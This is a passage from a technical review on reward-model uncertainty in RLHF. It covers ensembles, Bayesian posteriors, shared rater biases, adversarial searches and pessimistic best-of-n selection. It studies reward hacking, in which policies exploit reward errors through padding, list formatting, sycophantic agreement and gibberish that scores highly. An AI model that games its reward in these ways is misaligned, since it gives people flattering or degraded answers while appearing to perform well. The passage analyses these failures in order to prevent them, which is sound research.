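Every setting beat random pairs, but the results don't show that the uncertainty was responsible. With 1,400 labels, seeking uncertain outcomes worked as well as ignoring them. With 3,500, accuracy was highest when the choice of rival ignored uncertainty. Cercola and colleagues say this is because exploration matters less once the reward model has enough data. Another possible explanation is that comparing strong responses is useful in itself. A method that picked strong responses using only the predicted rewards would distinguish the two explanations, but the experiment didn't include one. The single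 run with 3,500 labels is also noisy, since random selection did worse there than with 1,400.

These findings don't directly contradict Gleave and Irving's negative result from 2022. Gleave and Irving only chose which existing pairs to label, while Cercola and colleagues also changed which responses people would compare. An improvement in Cercola and colleagues' experiment could come from better training pairs, even if the posterior's uncertainty tracked error no better than the earlier ensemble's did. They did not measure the correlation between the posterior's uncertainty and error.

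Later work on larger models also suggests that the predicted reward matters at least as much as the uncertainty. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) put an ensemble of small heads on a frozen network and chose pairs from the answers of 30 language models. One rule chose pairs only by how uncertain it was which answer would win. Two new rules, which favored pairs with a large predicted difference in quality while still using the uncertainty, produced better data for training reward models and for fine-tuning language models. The new rules matched or beat earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the labels.

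The largest reported saving in labels comes from Google DeepMind. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) matched ordinary RLHF on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. It used an ensemble of heads on a 9-billion-weight Gemma model to choose the responses, and a larger reward model to simulate the human choices. But it also updated the reward model and the policy continually as labels arrived, and changed the policy's training rule, so the tenfold saving does not isolate the effect of using uncertainty.

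In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models directly on preferences and found that their method of choosing data had almost no advantage over random choice. The method chose prompts by how varied the policy's own answers were, and pairs of answers by how far apart their implied rewards were. Neither quantity measures uncertainty about a reward model's parameters, so the result is less relevant here than it first appears.

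The best evidence that a small subspace can guide active learning comes from networks without pretraining. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, trained reward models with two hidden layers of 64 units each for simulated robots and mazes. They kept a Gaussian posterior over 200 directions in weight space, taken from the path of an initial training run, and updated it after each of 60 labels. Across 12 tasks, the subspace method predicted preferences as well as or better than an ensemble of five networks, dropout, a Laplace approximation and sampling over the last layer. Part of this advantage doesn't come from active selection, because the subspace method also did well with randomly chosen labels. However, choosing labels by expected information gain worked at least as well as choosing them at random for all five methods.

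These reward models could not inherit shared errors from a pretrained language model, so the result fits Gleave and Irving's explanation of their own failure. Their explanation also fits an earlier success they mention, in which disagreement within an ensemble improved learning in about three quarters of a set of robotics and Atari tasks. But these tasks also differ from judging summaries in their data and in how much a model can learn from one label. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether their method would work for reward models the size of large language models.

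## Reward errors that every model shares

Disagreement between reward models reveals only errors that they don't all share. To find shared errors, Eisenstein and colleagues ran reinforcement learning against the mean of a pretrain ensemble, and separately against each of its five members, then examined the policies' outputs. They found five recurring behaviors that the ensemble failed to prevent.

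| Task | Change during training | Pattern in the preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Share of answers formatted as lists rises to about 50% | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubles | Preferred summaries slightly longer |
| Reddit summaries | Longest text shared with the post doubles | Slight preference for copying |
| News summaries | Summaries become shorter | No preference data |
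| News summaries | Numbers become rarer | No preference data |

These habits probably have different causes. The reward for news summaries measured only agreement with the article, and a short summary without figures makes fewer claims that could conflict with it. That reward worked as intended, so any accurate copy of it would have led to the same habit. For the Reddit summaries, optimisation amplified a small bias in the labels. Lists are harder to explain, because they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. The models may have rewarded something that tends to come with lists. The habit also varied between models, since lists reached 50% with the ensemble but with only three of its five members.

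Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles give good uncertainty estimates near the decision boundary, where two answers are about equally good, but underestimate uncertainty far from the training data. Optimisation moves the policy into regions where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

Suppose five reward models add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every 100 extra words, and the correct amount is zero. An answer with 1,000 extra words gains 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The unearned reward grows about six times as fast as the standard deviation, so subtracting one standard deviation still leaves a gain of 8.4 points.

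Afrin and Shihab derive the general rule. Let each of $J$ models give a score equal to the true quality plus a shared error $c$ and an individual error $u_j$, all independent. Then

$$\text{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

The formula for expected disagreement does not include the shared error. With five models, a shared error variance of 1 and an individual error variance of 0.1, the ensemble mean has an error variance of 1.02 and the expected disagreement is 0.08. With no shared error and an individual error variance of 1, the mean has an error variance of 0.2 and the expected disagreement is 0.8. The second ensemble is therefore much more accurate, even though its expected disagreement is ten times as large.

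They also prove that no calculation on the scores alone can recover $c$. Adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every model's error would leave all the scores unchanged.

### Growing confidence in a wrong reward

A posterior has a similar limit, because Bayes' rule only compares parameter settings with one another. It can identify the best setting but not show that all of them are wrong. Berk proved in 1966 that when no setting matches the process behind the data, the posterior concentrates on the setting whose predicted probabilities have the smallest KL divergence from the real ones. Kleijn and van der Vaart showed in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (2012) that the posterior also becomes approximately Gaussian around that setting, with a variance that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ observations. *On Posterior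 Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which concentration needs stronger assumptions than it does for a correct model.

Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that people would value equally after careful reading, and they pick the one that is 100 words longer 60% of the time. The reward model assumes that choices depend only on what people want, so it fits a weight of $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$ per 100 words, although the correct weight is zero. With a flat prior, the posterior standard deviation of the weight after $n$ comparisons is $1/\sqrt{0.24\,n}$. The last column of the table gives the net gain in reward for an answer with 1,000 unnecessary words, after a penalty of three standard deviations.

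| Comparisons | Fitted weight | Standard deviation | Net gain from 1,000 extra words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.405 | 0.204 | −2.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.405 | 0.065 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.405 | 0.020 | 3.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.405 | 0.006 | 3.9 |

With 100 comparisons, the penalty works because the model's estimate of the effect of length is still uncertain. As data accumulate, the variance shrinks but the bias stays, so the penalty stops protecting against padding. The mistake is treating the fitted reward as what people want, and held-out labels from the same raters would not reveal it, because the model predicts their choices perfectly.

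The posterior can also understate uncertainty about the raters themselves. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that when the model is wrong, Bayesian intervals can be far too narrow or far too wide, even for the best-fitting parameter values. The Laplace approximation has the same problem because its width comes from the curvature of the same log posterior.

Dependence between labels can have a similar effect. Suppose that the 1,000 comparisons come from ten raters with 100 each, and that their rates of choosing the longer answer vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 15 points. The usual formula still gives the weight a standard deviation of 0.065. Across different groups of ten raters, the fitted weight would have a standard deviation of about 0.21, as if there were only 100 independent labels. More labels from the same ten people would barely reduce this variation. *Rater State Bias in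 RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that shared working conditions, such as sustained strain, may shift many raters in the same direction. In that case, checking the raters against one another would not remove the bias.

A more flexible model does not necessarily help. In *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved that posteriors over infinite-dimensional models also settle near the closest available distribution when the model excludes the true one. They also showed that in some regression problems, a Bayesian method that wrongly assumes Gaussian noise still learns the right function. A wrong assumption about noise can therefore be harmless, but this does not extend to an assumption that confuses raters' habits with quality.

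### What pairwise choices leave out

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, which is information that influences a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model. Examples are the rater's identity, the instructions the rater received and a momentary lapse of judgement. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of random pairs, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability of being chosen over another response. This ranking generally agrees with a ranking by average benefit to people if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response, but the two can differ otherwise.

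Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose one point from reading about the grant and 20% gain twenty points. Mentioning it then benefits users by 3.2 points on average. If all users choose the answer that is better for them, 80% of the labels favour leaving the grant out, and the reward model scores that answer higher by $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. After 1,000 comparisons, the standard deviation of this difference is 0.08.

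If the low-income students gained only two points, every label would be the same, but leaving the grant out would be right on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons with hidden context alone, even if it receives an unlimited number of them. This limit applies whether the posterior covers ten directions or every weight in the network.

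### Biases in recent reward models

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured five biases by rewriting answers to change mainly one feature at a time. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 answer pairs and compared the majority with the preferences of reward models and of language models used as judges. Across the five features, the models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. The four reward models came from the Gemma and Llama families but were trained on the same preference data.

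Those data contain some of the same biases. When only one of two answers was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Small biases like these can produce a strong preference in a reward model, because when two answers differ in a single feature, even a slight positive weight on that feature decides which scores higher. Models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs.

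On structure, the reward models disagreed with the human majority only about 15% of the time, so they had largely learned a preference that people have. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. The labels don't fully explain those errors, and some may come from features that the models use as shortcuts.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of the RewardBench 2 ranking. An older model rewarded long answers, while several newer ones, trained on data selected to remove that bias, penalised correct answers for being long. An ensemble of old and new models would disagree about length, and that disagreement could serve as a warning of length bias.

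All five models shared other biases. Each preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with an expression of doubt. Each also switched to incorrect answers suggested by the user on questions it had answered correctly without the suggestion, at rates from 24% to 63% depending on the model. Fein and colleagues don't report how often the five models failed on the same question, so we can't judge whether disagreement among them would reveal the error.

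They also tried to remove each bias by deleting one direction from the final embedding. This worked reasonably well for length, expressions of doubt and the position of an answer in a list. It failed for agreement with the user, because weakening agreement with wrong suggestions also weakened agreement with right ones. If the direction shared by both kinds of agreement is consistently rewarded in the training data, a last-layer posterior will have little uncertainty about it.

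Rewarding agreement with a user's mistaken view seems to be a widespread error. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) used a set of prompts that each contained such a view, and sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. Agreement earned the higher average reward on a similar share of prompts across reward model architectures. Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model labelled preferences under a written constitution that discourages flattery, but the reward fitted to its labels still gave flattery a positive weight.

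### Distance from the training data as a warning

An uncertainty estimate that rises with distance from the training data does not depend on disagreement between models, so it might flag an extreme response that all of them overrate. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend research on such estimates.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested such an estimate. Their network reads two responses together and converts the pair into an embedding $h$. A fixed set of random cosine functions turns $h$ into features $\phi(h)$, and a final layer of weights on those features predicts which response is better. Only these last weights have a posterior, with covariance $\Sigma$, and the uncertainty is

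$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi(h)^\top \Sigma\,\phi(h)}$$

where $\lambda$ is a scaling constant. In the Gaussian process that the cosine features approximate, an embedding far from all the training examples has almost nothing in common with them, so its variance returns to the full prior value. This is a restricted posterior whose features make distance count.

The uncertainty was higher on two test benchmarks than on data like the training set, and accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. One of the benchmarks, RM-Bench, tests whether a model can ignore style, so the estimate may catch some errors that many models share. Sending the most uncertain pairs to a stronger language model improved accuracy more than sending the same number of random pairs. However, the stronger model makes the corrections, and the uncertainty only determines which pairs it receives.

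Distance from the training data would probably help with some of the habits that Eisenstein and colleagues found, since a summary twice the usual length is unusual in itself. But lists made up 8% of the dialogue data, or roughly 3,500 of the responses used to train each reward model, so a single list is familiar. It is unusual for half of all answers to be lists. An uncertainty estimate for one response at a time cannot detect that, but a simple count over many responses would.

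In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue that distance-based methods don't account for systematic bias. They also show how bias can be mistaken for noise. In their example, an ensemble of regression networks failed to fit a rapidly changing function in a region with almost no noise, and estimated high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty there. They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately. Methods that train a second model to predict the first one's errors can handle bias, but for a reward model they would need examples with trustworthy scores.

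### Putting the missing cause into the model

A richer model of the raters can turn some systematic error into stated uncertainty. Siththaranjan and colleagues do this by predicting a distribution of rewards for each response, which represents how its value varies with hidden context. They tested this on the Anthropic HH dataset, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the model information about which criterion each label reflected. The table shows how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a chatbot's safety training.

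| Reward model | Labels | Prefers harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over fixed reward levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, penalising spread | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution helped only when the researchers penalised its spread, which roughly halved the failure rate of the standard model. They stress that this spread does not come from limited data, so it may remain even with unlimited data. It can therefore help detect conflicts between raters, which an ordinary posterior averages into one confident score. But it cannot reveal a bias that all raters share, such as a bias towards confident prose, because it depends on their disagreement.

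A shared weakness needs a parameter of its own. In the earlier example about length, let the raters' choices depend on $w + b$, where $w$ is the value that people place on 100 extra words and $b$ is the raters' bias. Give $w$ a prior standard deviation of 1 and $b$ one of 0.5, both centred on zero. Even unlimited comparisons determine only the sum, 0.405. The posterior for $w$ then has a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of

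$$\sqrt{\frac{1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25}} = 0.45$$

This uncertainty never shrinks, and the correct value of zero lies well within one standard deviation. The one added parameter captures an error that a posterior over billions of network weights could not, because none of those weights represented the raters' bias.

But the result depends on the two priors, which cannot be tested with the comparisons, and someone had to suspect in advance that length was a source of error. Caution about length also has drawbacks. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that part of the link between reward and length is real, because longer answers can contain more information. It also warns that suppressing one bias can redirect optimisation towards another.

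### Errors outside any posterior on the same data

A posterior depends only on the prior, the model and the labels. If two accounts of what people want would produce the same labels, and the model has no parameter that separates them, the posterior is the same whichever account is true, whether it covers the last layer, an adapter or the whole network. The resulting errors can come from habits that all raters share, differences in how much a choice matters to different people, and aims that the labelling task never mentioned, such as keeping the numbers in a news summary. A restricted posterior and a full one would differ little on these errors, because neither has the information needed to detect them. Missing features are an exception, since a full posterior may represent uncertainty about them.

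Evidence from another source can expose a shared error. Afrin and Shihab propose measuring each model's mistakes against two separate signals of quality, such as an exact checker and a judge that took no part in training. If the signals' errors are independent of each other and of the models' errors, the signals' errors drop out of the covariance between the two sets of measured mistakes, and what remains includes the models' shared error. This gives the typical size of the shared error over a set of responses, but not its size on any single response. Exact checkers exist mainly for tasks such as mathematics, where developers depend least on human preferences.

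## Search that favours errors marked as certain

An uncertainty estimate that works well on a fixed set of responses can fail once it helps to decide which responses win. Let a response's predicted reward be its true quality $q$ plus an error $e$, and let $s$ be its stated standard deviation. With a penalty factor $k$, optimisation then maximises

$$\tilde r = q + e - k s$$

A high score can come from real quality or from a large error $e$ combined with a small stated uncertainty $s$. If good responses are hard to improve, a harder search will increasingly select responses that the reward model overrates and marks as certain. A fixed test set doesn't have this problem, because researchers choose its responses without looking at $e$ or $s$.

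### A rare kind of error

Suppose a response is worth 0, the reward model scores it 3, and the penalty is 1.5 times the score's standard deviation. A standard deviation of 2 lowers the penalised score to 0, the correct value, but a standard deviation of 0.2 leaves it at 2.7.

Suppose that a reward model overrates 10% of a policy's responses by 3 points and scores the others correctly. The uncertainty estimate assigns a standard deviation of 2 to 90% of the overrated responses and 0.2 to everything else. On a random sample, the correlation between the stated standard deviation and the size of the error is 0.94, which would look excellent in any published test. But 1% of all responses are both overrated and marked as certain. The table gives the probability that best-of-n draws at least one such response when they make up 1% of all responses, and when they make up 0.1%.

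| Share overrated and marked as certain | 16 draws | 100 draws | 500 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 9.5% | 39% |

These figures depend on the draws being independent and the share being the same for every prompt. Real shares will differ between prompts, so some prompts would fail after a few draws and others almost never. Concluding that best-of-n also selects such a response requires assuming that no good response scores above 2.7.

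The penalty is still worth having. Without it, any of the overrated 10% could win, and 16 draws would include at least one of them 81% of the time. With it, reaching the same risk takes about 168 draws. An estimate that misses one error in ten therefore doesn't prevent the failure, but it multiplies the $n$ needed to reach it by about ten and adds about 2.3 to the KL divergence.

Rarity is much less of a protection in reinforcement learning, because the best policy weights responses exponentially by their reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of a response that scores 2.7 grows by a factor of about ten trillion relative to an ordinary one that scores −0.3. The high-scoring response would dominate the output even if the original policy wrote it once in a billion attempts, provided that it came up during training.

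Treating some weights as fixed never raises the variance computed from the same curvature matrix, so it can only add to the responses marked as certain. But searching with a posterior over all the weights doesn't necessarily find better responses, because it also raises the penalty on good ones.

### When a posterior would make the search safe

Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the basic problem arises in ordinary decisions. People who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even when every estimate is unbiased. If ten options are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 1.5 too high on average. Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods.

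A correct posterior fully corrects for the search's selection of a winning response. The search uses only the training data and random draws, so winning adds no information about a response's true reward beyond what the posterior already includes. Whether the winner beat 16 other responses or 16 million, its expected true reward equals its posterior mean.

That average is taken over all the reward functions that remain plausible given the data. Only one of them is true, and if people dislike list formatting that the comparisons never tested, the model can overrate thousands of selected answers for the same reason. It makes sense to use a penalty to protect against this kind of bad luck. But overoptimisation happens repeatedly in experiments, so bad luck seems a less likely explanation than a mean reward that is too high for strange text. A Gaussian prior centred on zero treats an unfamiliar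 feature as neutral, whereas most strange changes to a text make it worse. An uncertainty penalty may therefore help partly because it lowers the scores of unusual text, whether or not its standard deviations are accurate.

### How far a pessimist can move the reward

Hahami and colleagues derive the penalty from a contest with an adversary, who replaces the posterior distribution of a response's reward with a worse one, $Q$. The adversary pays for the change in proportion to its KL divergence from the posterior $p$:

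$$\tilde r = \min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

If $p$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the adversary's best choice is to shift the mean down by $\sigma^2/\beta$. This costs $\sigma^2/2\beta$, which leaves

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

The general expression, when applied to an ensemble's scores, gives the formula that the mean, lowest-score and variance rules come from. Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for the adversary and the policy's KL penalty, but note that the two values can differ.

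This pessimism helps little when the posterior is too narrow. To treat a response with a score of 3 as worth 0, the adversary must shift the mean by 3, which requires a KL divergence of $9/(2\sigma^2)$. That is 1.1 for a standard deviation of 2, and 112 for a standard deviation of 0.2. With $\beta = 0.5$, the penalised scores are −1 and 2.96 respectively. The penalty is proportional to the variance, so a standard deviation that is ten times too small makes the penalty a hundred times too small.

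Ensembles have a further weakness under search because a variance estimated from a few members is imprecise. Hahami and colleagues give an error of 71% for five members. If the members' scores for a response are independent draws from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2, five members will have a standard deviation below 1 about 9% of the time, and three members 22% of the time. The members are fixed, so a given response always gets the same estimate, but a search across many kinds of text will find those on which the members agree by chance.

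Restricted posteriors with a closed formula have the advantage of giving a search no sampling noise to exploit. For a last-layer posterior, the variance can be computed exactly from one pass through the network and one matrix multiplication. Hahami and colleagues favour this posterior because it takes little computation and its Gaussian form suits their formula. However, the frozen features cause systematic errors, which remain even when the variance is exact.

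### Adversarial tests of Bayesian networks

The most demanding test of an uncertainty estimate is to search for inputs on which it fails. In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues ran this test on Bayesian image classifiers, which several earlier papers had reported to be resistant to adversarial inputs. They found errors in the code behind four of those papers, and the reported robustness disappeared when they corrected the code. In one case, accuracy on altered images of handwritten digits fell from the published 97% to 2%.

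They then tested four methods on networks of their own, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the closest practical approximation to a full posterior. Small alterations to images of digits, chosen to cause mistakes, reduced that method's accuracy from 99.3% to 0.6%, about the same as for an ordinary network.

A Bayesian network could still be useful if it were uncertain about these mistakes. To measure this, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of ordinary and altered images, let the network decline to classify those it was most uncertain about, and averaged its accuracy over many thresholds. A perfect detector would score about 87.5, a random one would score 50, and one that rejected all the ordinary images first would score 12.5.

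| Method | Digits, search for mistakes | Digits, search for confident mistakes | Clothing, search for mistakes | Clothing, search for confident mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 63 | 60 | 48 | 41 |
| Dropout | 25 | 27 | 32 | 29 |
| Variational, over weights | 35 | 20 | 31 | 25 |
| Variational, over functions | 39 | 18 | 31 | 24 |

Even when the search selected only for mistakes, the three approximate methods were more certain about the altered images than about the ordinary ones. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's uncertainty was still somewhat useful for telling the two apart on digits, but it was close to random on clothing. So a better approximation to the full posterior helped, but not nearly enough to make uncertainty a reliable warning of errors.

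The result applies only partly to reward models. The tests used a classifier's total uncertainty, which automatically falls when a search pushes the network towards a confident wrong label. A high reward does not automatically come with a low epistemic standard deviation. However, when Feng and colleagues re-examined one earlier detection study, they reported that epistemic uncertainty had no advantage.

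Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, come closest to comparing restricted with full uncertainty in this setting. They conclude that random weights in an image network's final classifier give enough robustness without random weights in the feature-extracting layers. But they generated the altered test images against an ordinary network with fixed weights, so the experiment doesn't show how either Bayesian version would fare against a search aimed at it. Feng and colleagues add that no code was available to check the result.

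### Adversarial tests of reward models

Deliberate search also exposes failures in leading reward models. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) looked for poor responses that scored highly on three models near the top of the RewardBench ranking, which had 27, 70 and 340 billion weights. Human judges agreed that the model had given the worse response the higher score in 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs, respectively. Some of the highly scored responses contained gibberish.

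The study also measured how disagreement between two reward models, which differed only in their random seed, relates to quality as scored by a gold model. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses from the adversarial search. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative about quality when it is high but not very informative when it is low.

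The weak correlation matters more for a penalty. Bukharin and colleagues searched for responses on which the models disagree, while a policy trained with a penalty moves towards responses on which they agree. The −0.70 also partly reflects the design, since the search rewarded low scores from the second model, which was trained on the gold model's labels. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss responses that all the reward models overrate.

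The remedy is to add about 1,000 of the overrated responses to the training data as the losing side of new comparisons. After two rounds, the same search no longer succeeded. In the gold-model experiment, policies trained on the improved reward models did at least as well as policies trained on an ensemble's mean, or on its mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. With real preference data, training also stayed useful for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. The procedure takes about three times the computation of ordinary RLHF. The added comparisons correct the reward itself, so the benefit doesn't depend on measuring uncertainty accurately for every response a later policy might produce.

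### Pessimistic best-of-n

Best-of-n is easier to analyse than reinforcement learning because it can make no response more than $n$ times as likely as it was before. If $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary draws, the mean squared error on selected responses is therefore at most $n\varepsilon^2$, and the average error is at most

$$\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the loss from best-of-n can grow at this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. The worst cases involve rare responses with large errors. If 1% of responses are overrated by 3 points and the rest are scored correctly, $\varepsilon^2$ is only 0.09, but the bound reaches 1.2 points at 16 draws and 3 points at 100. The actual average errors would be 0.4 and 1.9.

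Huang and colleagues propose sampling responses with a probability that grows in proportion to how far the score exceeds a threshold, rather than exponentially. If the strength of this restraint is fixed, their guarantee doesn't get worse with more draws. The method doesn't estimate uncertainty for individual responses.

Another option is to stop at the right $n$. Suppose that responses ranked by penalised score have a true quality equal to their percentile, from 0 to 1, except that the top 1% are worthless. The expected quality of the winner is then

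$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,(0.99)^{n+1}$$

If the top-scoring 1% of candidates are worthless, the expected true value of the highest-scoring draw peaks at 0.81, with nine or ten draws. If only the top 0.1% are worthless, it peaks at 0.94, with 31 draws. Making the hidden errors ten times rarer therefore only about triples the number of draws worth making.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) offers an algorithm that finds the best number of draws, $n$, but it needs true rewards for a sample of responses. The paper relies on a theorem that the average true reward either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or changes direction exactly once. The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses in the lower half of the proxy scores and for those between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles, and 0 for all others. Its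 average is then 0.60 with one draw, 0.39 with three, 0.95 with fifty and 0.01 with 5,000, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion holds in the usual case where the true reward rises with the proxy score up to some point and then falls.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) report the most direct test of a penalty on individual responses. They trained a small network on a language model's answers to school mathematics problems to predict the internal features that a reward model computes from a text. An answer is probably unusual if the network predicts its features poorly, so they subtracted the squared prediction error from the reward. The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly when one response is chosen from 512.

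| Selection by | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Low prediction error alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combination fell only 1.5 points from its peak, compared with 7.7 for the reward alone. But choosing the most familiar answer, without using the reward, did nearly as well there and better on the two harder sets. The penalty therefore seems to work mainly because typical answers are more often correct. Format probably matters too, since in the paper's example the overrated answer didn't follow the required format and the preferred one did.

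Predicting the reward model's features also worked better than predicting the output of a random network. It gave 81.0% at 512 draws, against at most 74.9% for the random network. Larger predictors reproduced the features more accurately but gave slightly worse selections. Yu and colleagues suggest that these predictors also predicted the features of unusual answers too well.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) change the reward model instead of adding a penalty afterwards, in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. They repeatedly select responses with best-of-n and train the reward model to score these lower relative to reference responses, while still fitting it to the human comparisons. On Reddit summaries, this raised the win rate of best-of-n against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%.

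Their method has a close connection to the full posterior. Let $g$ be the gradient of the score difference between the selected and reference responses, $H$ the curvature of the loss on the comparisons, and $c$ the weight on fitting them. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, training minimises

$$g^\top\delta + \frac{c}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

The solution is $\delta = -H^{-1}g/c$, which lowers the score difference by $g^\top H^{-1}g/c$. If $H$ includes a prior term, this reduction is the Laplace variance divided by $c$, or the restricted variance divided by $c$ when only an adapter or the last layer can change. Training can therefore apply something close to a full-network penalty without storing the covariance matrix, although the approximation fails for large changes.

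None of these studies compares restricted with full uncertainty under equal optimisation pressure, and the earlier experiments with policies changed the size or design of the reward model along with the uncertainty method. Best-of-n would make a fair comparison relatively easy, since researchers could rerank the same pool of responses with each posterior. Each method would need its own penalty factor, tuned on separate prompts, to keep differences in overall scale from deciding the result.
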